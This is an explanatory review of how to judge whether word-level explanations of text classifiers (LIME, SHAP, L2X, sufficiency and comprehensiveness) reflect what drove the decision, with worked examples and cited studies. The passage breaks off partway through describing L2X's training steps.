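# Outside-in explanations of text classifiers: when are the selected words the ones that drove the decision?

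## What a faithful word explanation would have to get right

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which contain many numerical parameters but no written rules that a person could look up. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, uses the term "black box" for any AI system whose inner workings and rationale people cannot access or understand. People who run a classifier or are affected by its decisions often ask which words led to a given label, and several kinds of software will select a handful of words in response. Those words are evidence about the classifier only if the classifier relied on them, a property researchers call faithfulness.

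A classifier usually computes a score for each category, most often a probability between 0 and 1. Let x be a document and s(x) the probability of the category that the classifier chose for it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) keep that category fixed when they run altered versions of the document through the classifier. If the classifier labeled a full review "negative", the score of a shortened version is still its probability of being "negative", even if the classifier would now label it "positive".

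A word explanation can be an attribution or a rationale. An attribution gives every word a number for how much it contributed to the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a way of distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the features of the input. A rationale is a subset of the words, without numbers. Keeping only the k highest-scoring words turns an attribution into a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, set k to the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset. This rule is convenient, but it bases the explanation's length on what people marked, and the classifier may have relied on far fewer or far more words.

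### Explaining from outside and from inside

An outside-in explanation relies only on queries to the classifier. The procedure is to submit a document and altered versions of it, record the scores, and infer from them which words mattered. Leslie calls this "external or post-hoc explanation" and mentions two common methods: testing how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, and building a simpler proxy model that imitates the classifier. He contrasts it with internal explanation, which tries to make clear how the parts of the system work.

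Inside methods need access to the network itself. Some compute gradients, which measure how fast the score would change if the numerical representation of a word shifted slightly. Others read off attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each position in the text when it processes another. The most ambitious methods study activations, the intermediate values the network computes on the way to its output, and change them to see what happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this last line of work, known as mechanistic interpretability.

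"Post-hoc" and "outside-in" overlap but are not synonyms. A gradient method is post-hoc because it explains a model that has already been trained, but it is not outside-in because it needs the model's internals. A reader also can't tell from an explanation's form which kind of method produced it. DeYoung and colleagues produced a score per word for the same networks using gradients, attention weights and LIME, an outside-in method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to variations of one document.

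Outside-in methods work on any classifier, including one available only through a paid interface, but they don't reveal its mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour can carry out radically different computations, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. No number of queries on which the two models agree could distinguish them. However, a word explanation only has to identify the information the classifier used, not how the classifier used it. Inside methods can also be incomplete, since an analyst may find one computation that contributes to an output and miss others.

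Attribution methods need assumptions even when they have access to the classifier's internals. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of them. To measure what a word contributes, a method has to compare the document with a version that lacks the word, which might be deleted, blanked out or replaced by an average value. These choices can produce different attributions for the same prediction.

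### Faithful, plausible, accurate, true

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the opinion piece that most later work cites for its vocabulary, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a system with an added component, trained on justifications that people wrote, that writes a justification for each decision. These justifications will tend to sound right because they imitate text that sounded right, but nothing in the system's construction ties them to the decision.

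They consider plausible but unfaithful explanations dangerous in places such as courtrooms. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, may believe the explanation shows how the model actually reached the prediction. If it doesn't, the judge could be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. People cannot tell whether it matches the model's reasoning; if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring whether people perform better with the explanation's help, because an unfaithful explanation can improve performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.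 Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would give a false account of the classifier's reasons.

Human-marked passages are no better as a standard. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, trained a neural network to predict how favourably beer reviews rated a beer's aroma. For some of the reviews, a human annotator had selected the sentences about aroma. When the researchers masked everything except those sentences, the network's score often fell too low to preserve its decision. So in many reviews the network had used something other than the evidence a person would use.

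Faithfulness is also separate from the classifier's accuracy. A wrong prediction has reasons too, and a developer needs to know them to fix the error. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude gold labels, the correct answers supplied by people, from any test of faithfulness because these labels bring in a view of what the model should have done. If a classifier marks a glowing review as negative because it mentions a particular airline, a faithful explanation names the airline, even though most readers would find that explanation implausible.

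A faithful explanation also doesn't show that the chosen words are good evidence about the world. Carter and colleagues trained a second network, of a different design, on the same beer reviews and got similar performance. The words that were enough for one network's decision were typically not enough for the other's. One network often needed only generally positive phrases such as "delicious" or "very nice", which have little to do with smell in particular, while combinations such as "complex aroma" came mostly from the other network. Someone asking which words describe the beer's aroma would want the same answer for both networks, but a faithful explanation has to give the words each network relied on, and those differed.

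### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Having separated faithfulness from its neighbours, Jacovi and Goldberg ask how researchers were in practice deciding whether a method had it. They find three assumptions underneath the tests then in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
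- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

They report these as the field's working assumptions without endorsing them, and the caution is justified. Barez and colleagues observe that identical behaviour can hide different computations, which directly contradicts the assumption about two models. The assumption that words contribute independently makes a list of word scores look like a complete account, but words seldom work that way. For example, "not" contributes little by itself and a great deal in front of "good".

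Researchers mostly used such assumptions to look for a case in which a method broke one of them, and then concluded that the method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because every method will eventually fail. They argue that an explanation approximates the reasoning process and so loses information, which means it must differ from the reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness by task and by input instead. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering. It might also be faithful enough only for certain inputs, perhaps a neighbourhood of similar documents.

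Researchers have kept to this view. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which studies verbal descriptions of a network's internal activations, adopts it explicitly and treats the results of its own checks as a matter of degree.

The argument from lost information is strongest against explanations that purport to convey the whole reasoning process, and weaker against narrow statements. For example, one query settles whether the statement "The classifier still gives this review 0.95 when only these four words remain" is correct. Shanklin and colleagues similarly hold that the general demand for faithfulness doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to state about the model, and that once someone specifies this, the explanation can be judged definitively. Much of the apparent grey area may exist because users have never decided what their explanations are meant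 to state.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Nobody can observe a classifier's reasons directly, so researchers measure something nearby. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Two of the most widely used for rationales come from DeYoung and colleagues, who built on earlier work. Both compare the score of the full document with the score after a deletion. For a document x and a rationale R:

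sufficiency = s(x) − s(R only)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency measures how much the classifier's score drops when only the rationale is kept. A low value is good because it means the selected words are enough to support the decision on their own. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when only the rationale is removed. A high value is good because it means the classifier depended on those words. Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without the rationale, which is evidence against that rationale.

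Neither formula refers to human opinion or to the correct label, so both respect Jacovi and Goldberg's restrictions. Both also require only queries to the classifier. A known weakness is that a review stripped of most of its words is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The two formulas can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They are still in regular use, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses them to study how methods for reducing bias affect the faithfulness of explanations.

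One method's explanations can be more plausible than another's but less faithful. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each method's ranking of words with the passages that people had marked, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement. Attention weights scored 0.417 and LIME only 0.280, hardly better than the 0.259 for randomly assigned scores. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much deleting the highest-ranked words weakens the prediction. Averaged over rationales of several lengths, it scored 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The two standards do not always conflict. LIME scored higher than attention on both for a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

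### When either of two words would do

Suppose a film review contains the words "awful" and "terrible", and a classifier labels it "negative". Suppose also that the score for "negative" depends only on which of these two words are in the text.

| Words present | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| "awful" and "terrible" | 0.98 |
| "awful" only | 0.95 |
| "terrible" only | 0.95 |
| neither | 0.40 |

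For the rationale {awful}, the score with that word alone is 0.95, so sufficiency is 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, which is close to ideal. Removing "awful" leaves "terrible" in the review, and the score is again 0.95. Comprehensiveness is therefore also 0.03, which is close to the worst non-negative result. "Awful" is thus sufficient for the decision but not necessary. The rationale {terrible} gets the same numbers. For the two words together, sufficiency is 0 and comprehensiveness is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58.

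"Awful" does only slightly better on comprehensiveness than a filler word such as "film", whose removal doesn't change the classifier's score. The two words differ much more on sufficiency, because a review reduced to "film" scores 0.40, which is 0.58 lower than the full review.

Attribution scores have the same problem. Deleting one word at a time from the full review gives each word a score of 0.03, so the two together account for only 0.06 of a total difference of 0.58. Adding one word at a time to a text that has neither gives each word 0.55, and the sum of 1.10 is almost twice the total difference. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. The word added first contributes 0.55 and the word added second contributes 0.03, so each receives an average of 0.29, and the two sum to 0.58. All three calculations are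 correct, but 0.29 is not the effect of any single deletion or addition a person could make to this review.

Part of the redundancy comes from the scale, because probabilities have little room to rise near 1. Many analysts prefer log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no ceiling. On that scale the first word added raises the score by about 3.35 and the second by about 0.95. Removing one word then produces 22 per cent of the drop from removing both, compared with 5 per cent on the probability scale, so the redundancy is smaller but still present.

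*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the output within some tolerance of its original value. A set is necessary if removing it moves the output to a baseline, which is the average output when the model has no information about the particular input. Here the baseline is 0.40. Keeping "awful" leaves the score 0.03 from the original, but removing it leaves the score 0.55 from the baseline, so the word is sufficient but not necessary. This can happen whenever important features remain outside the chosen set. The paper proposes searching for a small set that is both sufficient and necessary, which for this review would return the pair. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needed both words together or either would have been enough.

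Real documents show the same pattern. Carter and colleagues designed a procedure that masks the least important words one by one to find a small set that still keeps the score above a threshold. It then removes that set and repeats the search on the remaining words until they no longer support the decision. In one beer review, they found three sets with no words in common, each enough for the network to predict a good aroma. With a threshold of 0.85, the procedure would return {awful} and {terrible} separately for the invented review, whereas a single rationale would include only one of them.

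Looking inside the classifier may not settle which word drove the decision. Philosophers of causation have long discussed a case in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If only one of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows that the same problem arises when researchers switch individual parts of a network on and off. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, disabling either one changes almost nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Mueller adds that effects inside networks are more often additive than redundant, in which case disabling each part has a measurable effect, and that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy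 in large language models.

Internal access can break some ties. If an analyst saw that a classifier read the review from left to right and stopped at the first strongly negative word, the analyst could justify naming that word and ignoring the other. But if the network registers both words, adds up their evidence and levels off near the top, the analyst can know all four scores and the computation behind them and still have no reason to rank "awful" above "terrible". The meaning of "the words that drove the decision" is still unsettled. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a reader can take a rationale to mean either that the prediction depends on its words or that its words are enough to support the prediction. {awful} is enough to support the prediction, but the prediction does not depend on it. If a reviewer took the rationale as advice and deleted "awful", the classifier would still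 label the review negative, at 0.95.

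## LIME: fitting a simple model around one document

Deleting one word at a time underrates redundant words, because the classifier is never tested on a review with both "awful" and "terrible" removed. LIME, the best-known outside-in method, deletes random combinations of words instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) named it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and the name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" refers to its outside-in approach, and "local" means that it tries to describe the classifier's behaviour only on documents close to the one being explained. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

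### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first lists the document's distinct words and gives each a binary variable, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original document is all ones. The classifier may represent text in a much less readable form, such as long vectors of numbers, but the explanation uses only these binary variables so that a person can follow it.

The software then makes altered copies of the document, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it draws a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them (Mardaoui and Garreau, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, 2020). The developers' blog post *LIME* (2016) gives the example "I hate this movie", whose copies include "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". LIME submits each copy to the classifier and records the score. Ribeiro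 and colleagues could explain one prediction of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop.

Copies that have lost few words count for more. In the text version, a copy's weight depends only on r, the share of distinct words it has lost:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − r))² / 2ν²)

The width ν, 0.25 by default, controls how fast the weight falls. With this default, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has a weight of 0.02. The weight doesn't depend on which words are missing, so deleting "not" from "not good" reduces it exactly as much as deleting "the" from somewhere else.

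Finally, LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier on these copies. The surrogate is linear: it starts from a constant, the intercept, and adds a fixed coefficient for each word that is present. LIME chooses the intercept and coefficients that make this sum, taken over all the copies, as small as possible:

Σ weight × (classifier's score − surrogate's prediction)²

The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. Few people want to read a coefficient for every word, so the user sets a limit of K words. Ribeiro and colleagues select these words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refit the surrogate using only those words.

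### Fitting the two-word review

The invented review with "awful" and "terrible" has only four versions that matter, so we can fit the model by hand. Suppose all four have equal weight. The two versions containing "awful" have an average score of 0.965, and the two without it average 0.675, so the coefficient of "awful" is the difference, 0.29. The coefficient of "terrible" is also 0.29, and the intercept is 0.53.

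For the full review, the surrogate predicts 0.53 + 0.29 + 0.29 = 1.11, which is impossible for a probability, while the classifier's score is 0.98. For a review with neither word, the surrogate predicts 0.53 and the classifier's score is 0.40. Because the surrogate is linear, it adds 0.29 for each negative word, but the classifier's score barely rises when the second word is added.

Suppose the review consists of just these two words and LIME uses its default weights. LIME gives the version with neither word a weight of 0.0003, because nothing of the review remains. The surrogate can therefore predict that version's score badly with almost no increase in its weighted error.

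| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| one of the two | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| neither | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| *coefficient of each word* | | *0.29* | *0.03* |

The surrogate with default weights matches the classifier almost perfectly for small changes, and it makes both words look unimportant. The result also depends on the review's length. In a very long review whose other words have no effect on the score, a copy can lose both "awful" and "terrible" and still keep most of its text, so its weight stays high. A surrogate limited to those two words then gives each about 0.22. The classifier treats the two words identically in all of these calculations, but the coefficients differ because "near the document" means something different in each.

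With K = 1, the surrogate can use only one of the words. They are equally useful, so chance variation in the random copies determines which one is selected. Under equal weights, the selected word still gets 0.29. If that word is "awful", the reader sees "awful: 0.29" and can't tell that "terrible" would have worked as well.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the document. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) criticises LIME for displaying the surrogate's coefficients without its predictions, and reports large errors in those predictions. A user who saw the surrogate's 1.11 next to the classifier's 0.98 would at least know that the additive explanation was only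 roughly right.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, the average of a word's effect over every order of adding the words, also gives each word 0.29. For a document of M words, the value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ s(S and i) − s(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

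Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Shapley values as a general standard for attributions, under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that, like LIME's, consist of a base value plus a score for each feature, and they prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The base value and the scores add up exactly to the classifier's output.
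- A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- If the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not go down.

They also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. These weights are infinite for the full document and the empty one, so the surrogate must match the classifier's scores on both. For the two-word review, those scores are 0.98 and 0.40, and each word gets half of the 0.58 difference. SHAP's word scores therefore add up to the correct total, but all of the surrogate's error falls on the one-word reviews, for which it predicts 0.69, well below the classifier's 0.95. SHAP gives the same word scores as the equal-weight version of LIME here only because the review has two words. With three or more, the scores can differ.

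Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's usual weights as heuristic and show that these weights can violate the conditions on totals or on consistency. Their uniqueness result supports SHAP only once somebody has decided what an absent word means. They define absence through the average output given the words that remain. Because that average is hard to compute, practical versions often assume that features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

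### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that was much worse than its accuracy suggested. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate posts from two internet discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism. It correctly labeled 94 per cent of the posts kept out of its training. But to explain one prediction, LIME selected words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", which is part of the message header, appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group.

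The researchers then tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each of the two subjects. The classifier labelled 57.3 per cent of them correctly, when guessing would get half. They also trained a second version after manually removing many of the features that would not generalise. This version scored 69.0 per cent on the web pages, but its 88.6 per cent on the original test posts was lower than the first version's score. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

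The drop on new pages is strong evidence that the original classifier depended on peculiarities of the newsgroups. It is weaker evidence about the words LIME chose for the particular post, because the cleaning removed many features at once. The developers' blog post reports a more direct check on a random forest trained on the same two groups. For one post, the forest gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. The surrogate therefore predicted that deleting both words would lower the probability to about 0.31, and it did. Although this is only one example, the check could have shown that the surrogate was wrong.

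Ribeiro and colleagues next asked whether people could use such explanations to choose between the original and the cleaned classifier. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents, with explanations of up to six words from each classifier side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a greedy procedure that deletes the most influential words one by one until the label changes. The documents were picked either at random or by an algorithm that aims for a varied set covering the most important words. They tested each combination of explanation method and document selection method with 100 workers.

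Workers did well in all four conditions, but better with LIME than with the greedy procedure, and better with the varied documents than with random ones. This shows that the explanations carried useful information about the classifiers. It does not show that the explanations were faithful, since unfaithful explanations can also help people, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing whether the classifier relied on the selected words. New workers used LIME's explanations of the bad classifier to mark words it shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process with other workers for two more rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose. Each finished classifier took just under 11 minutes of work, and the researchers deleted an average of 200 words when the algorithm chose the documents.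 If the classifier hadn't relied on the words in its explanations, deleting them should have changed little. But the workers used common sense to choose which words to delete, so the experiment can't show how many of the sensible-looking words mattered.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

With most classifiers, nobody has a list of the right words to compare an explanation with, so Ribeiro and colleagues explained classifiers that are simple enough to read. They trained two kinds of classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. One was sparse logistic regression, which adds up weights for a small number of words and converts the sum into a probability. The other was a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about the words. They limited each classifier to at most 10 features per review, so they knew exactly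 which features it used.

They then asked each explanation method for 10 words and measured recall, the fraction of the classifier's own features that appeared among them. LIME's average recall was above 90 per cent for both kinds of classifier on both datasets. The greedy procedure did substantially worse on decision trees, where changing one feature at a time often has no effect on the prediction. This is the same problem as with "awful" and "terrible", and in this experiment LIME overcame it by deleting random combinations of words.

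Recall does not penalize irrelevant words. If a tree used four words for some review, an explanation could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still score 100 per cent. Recall also ignores the sizes of the coefficients. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME's scores with the true contributions in logistic regression and naive Bayes, another simple classifier that adds up evidence word by word. LIME was the most accurate of three methods when the researchers measured similarity by distance or angle, but a rival called LPI was often better when they compared only the order of the features. The results varied by dataset and by individual prediction.

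Mardaoui and Garreau worked out, for some simple classifiers, the coefficients LIME would reach with unlimited copies. For a small decision tree that checks whether certain words are present, those words get large coefficients and all the others get values near zero. For a linear classifier, a word's coefficient is about 1.36 times its true contribution. This factor is the same for every word, so the coefficients show the words' relative contributions correctly.

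This may not hold for a neural network. The classifiers in the recall test treated a review as a bag of words, ignoring order, and LIME's switches describe such an input almost completely. A neural network can respond to combinations such as "not good", which separate coefficients cannot express. It can also rely slightly on each of hundreds of words, and then a list of 10 omits most of what it used, however well LIME works. A review with half its words missing is also an unusual input for a network trained on whole sentences, though not for a bag-of-words classifier.

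*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the theory towards neural networks by deriving LIME's coefficients for a simple attention-based classifier. Under a restrictive assumption about document length, the coefficients are approximately the attention weights, rescaled and shifted, and are quite different from gradient-based explanations. The formula closely matched LIME's output. The result doesn't cover large language models, which stack many attention layers.

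The evidence for larger networks is indirect. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) used LIME to explain predictions from four sizes of the language model DeBERTa, from 22 million to 304 million parameters, in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*. They used 100 examples from each of three datasets. On commonsense questions, the average comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations rose from 0.304 for the smallest model to 0.391 for the largest. It rose less, and less steadily, on the two datasets of sentence pairs. So deleting the words LIME ranked highest weakened these networks' predictions.

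LIME's explanations did not agree more closely with the words people had highlighted as the models got larger, and the researchers took this as a sign that the explanations did not match the models' internal processes. That doesn't follow, because a larger model may be right more often for reasons that differ from a person's, and LIME may be identifying those reasons correctly. No one had a list of the words DeBERTa used, so LIME's explanations could not be checked against one, as they were for the 90 per cent result.

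### Different runs, different words

Because LIME deletes words at random, running it twice on the same document can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most common criticism of the method. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured it by running LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and counting how often each word was selected. Their naive Bayes classifiers were about 91 and 92 per cent accurate. Every run on one post about cryptography selected the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", but the selected words could vary between runs on the posts about Christianity and atheism.

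Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes LIME return the same list each time. This only hides the instability, since another seed might have given another list. Making more copies is a better remedy. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number needed to guarantee this is impractically large. Their formula for it includes the factor e^(10/ν²), which is more than 10^69 at the default width. In practice, 5,000 copies of short reviews were enough for the average coefficients to match Mardaoui and Garreau's predictions closely.

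Using more copies cannot remove the dependence on the width ν. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The choice of width would therefore determine whether the word appeared as evidence for or against the label, even if the results at each width were perfectly repeatable. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

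Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect in artificial data with eight numerical features. They divided the data into six regions and used a different set of three features to determine the label in each. For several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions from one another and missed those that determined the label within the region. When they sampled ten times closer to one data point, LIME found the local features. However, the random forest being explained may not have learned to use those features, even though they were used to generate the data.

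Several LIME variants try to make explanations steadier, for example by testing how many copies are needed or by choosing the width automatically. Knab and colleagues found it hard to tell which work best. About half of the variants in their survey came without code, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. Most of the surveyed variants were for images or tables, and only two were specifically for text. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite its documented instability.

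Some of the variation is informative. If "awful" appears in half the runs and "terrible" in the other half, it is probably because either word would serve in the explanation. A user can see this from the selection frequencies over 100 runs, but not from a single run.

### Rewriting words instead of deleting them

Other researchers have changed what LIME does to the text. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), a common adjustment is to replace a word with a neutral placeholder, which keeps the length stable. *Noiser* (2025) leaves all the words in place and adds noise to their numerical representations, small enough that the prediction stays the same. This keeps the input closer to normal text, but it requires access to those representations, so it is not an outside-in method. LLiMe, a 2025 method, has a language model paraphrase the document. The paraphrases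 are fluent, but each one changes many words at once, so it is hard to tell which change moved the score.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Polat and colleagues (2026) aim to make fluent copies of a document while controlling which words change. They choose which words to keep and which to replace, then have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps without altering the kept words. They instruct it to preserve the classifier's original label in half of the copies and to choose words that push the text towards a different label in the other half. They make only 20 copies of each document and fit a linear surrogate to the classifier's scores, much as LIME does.

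They tested the method on BERT, a widely used neural network, with 50 examples from each of three datasets: sentiment in film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen word from the reference explanation ranks above a randomly chosen word outside it. Scoring words at random would give about 0.5.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME-LLM | Gain |
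|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 | 34% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 | 87% |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 | 135% |

The reference explanations are words that people considered important. Those for the hateful posts came with the dataset. For the other two datasets, two human annotators labeled the words according to the main text, but according to an appendix they verified explanations that a language model had drafted. Either way, the scores measure plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues repeatedly call them a measure of fidelity. They also used only examples that BERT had classified correctly, where the words that drove its decision are more likely to match the ones a person would choose.

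The percentages look large partly because LIME's scores are so low. On the grammar task, LIME scored 0.255, while an explanation without any signal would score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. The ranking was therefore strongly related to the human labels, but in the wrong direction, which contradicts Mihaila and colleagues' claim that broken sentences provide no signal. This could be a real effect of deleting words from already ungrammatical sentences, or a result of how the comparison handled positive and negative coefficients.

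LIME-LLM's design may also favour human-looking answers, because when the aim is to change the label, it preferentially replaces words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Replacing a word also measures something different from deleting it. If the language model replaces "awful" with "great", the new score reflects both adding "great" and removing "awful". That could be an advantage for the invented review, since a new positive word might lower the score even with "terrible" still there. But the coefficient for "awful" would then partly describe how the classifier responds to "great", which was never in the review.

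The choice of language model also affects the score, even when the classifier stays the same. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, the score on hateful posts fell from 0.627 to 0.550. Replacing Claude with Gemini 3 Flash raised it to 0.659.

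## L2X: training a second network to pick ten words

LIME makes thousands of new queries for every document it explains. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, proposed doing most of the computation once. Their method, L2X, trains a neural network called a selector on a large collection of documents. The trained selector can then pick out the important words of a new document almost instantly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call such methods "amortized" because they spread the computation used in training over everything the selector later explains. They list earlier work on images by Dabkowski and Gal (2017) as another example.

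L2X gives a rationale of k words, and the user sets k before training.

### Choosing words by how much they reveal

Chen and colleagues define a good rationale through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities A and B, it is

I(A; B) = average of log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

and it is zero when they are unrelated. Suppose a classifier labels half of all reviews "negative". Someone who has to guess the label of an unseen review faces one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If a few words from each review always make one label 95 per cent likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so the words carry 0.71 bits of information about the label. Words that make one label only 60 per cent likely carry 0.03 bits.

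L2X looks for the selector that achieves

maximum I(X_S; Y)

where X_S is the content of the k words selected from document X, and Y is the classifier's output. The correct labels play no part, so L2X tries to explain the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes.

Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal selector would pick the k words in each document that make the classifier's output least surprising on average. The surprise is log(1/P(Y | x_S)), where P(Y | x_S) is the probability of an output given only the selected words, averaged over all documents that contain them. This differs from the score the classifier would give this document with all other words deleted, which is the kind of score LIME uses.

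The difference matters for faithfulness because the selector can choose a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier adds up small contributions from dozens of words of praise and ignores names, and that reviews of one director's films are nearly always full of praise. The director's name may then predict the classifier's output better than any single word of praise, in which case an ideal selector with k = 1 would choose the name. The selector would also choose between "awful" and "terrible" in the invented review based on which word better predicts the classifier's output across the whole collection, even though the classifier treats them identically here.

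L2X does not have to assume that words contribute independently, because it scores sets of words together. Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with ten numerical features, where the label depended on the product of the first two. Neither feature gives any information about the label without the other. L2X was among the best methods at recovering the two features from a neural network trained on these data, but SHAP did equally well, even though its explanations are additive. Because the network's error rate was low, the researchers assumed that it had learned to use the right features.

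### Training the selector

For a real classifier, nobody can compute P(Y | x_S), because that would require averaging over every possible document containing the selected words. L2X replaces it with an estimate, Q(Y | x_S), from a second neural network, the predictor. The replacement is safe in one direction:

average of log P(Y | x_S) ≥ average of log Q(Y | x_S)

The two sides are equal only if the predictor's probabilities are exactly right. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. Raising it guarantees a higher minimum for the mutual information, but a weak predictor can make informative words look uninformative.

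Searching through the possible rationales is also a problem. A 231-word review has about 10^17 different sets of ten words. Neural networks normally learn by making small changes to their parameters in whatever direction improves the result, but a small change to the selector usually leaves the same ten words selected, so it doesn't show which direction is better.

The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the yes-or-no choice with weights that can change gradually. The selector gives each word i a probability p(i), and L2X adds random noise G(i) to its logarithm. The word's weight is then

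C(i) = exp[(log p(i) + G(i)) / τ] / Σ exp[(log p(j) + G(j)) / τ]

where the sum runs over all the words. The temperature τ controls how close this comes to a real choice. If two words have noisy values of 1.0 and 0.8, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, which gives 0.88 and 0.12. To select k words, L2X draws k sets of weights and keeps each word's largest weight. Two draws can favour the same word, so fewer than k words may stand out during training.

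Each training step goes as follows:

1. The classifier processes a batch of complete documents and returns its probabilities.
2. The selector reads the same documents in full and scores every word.
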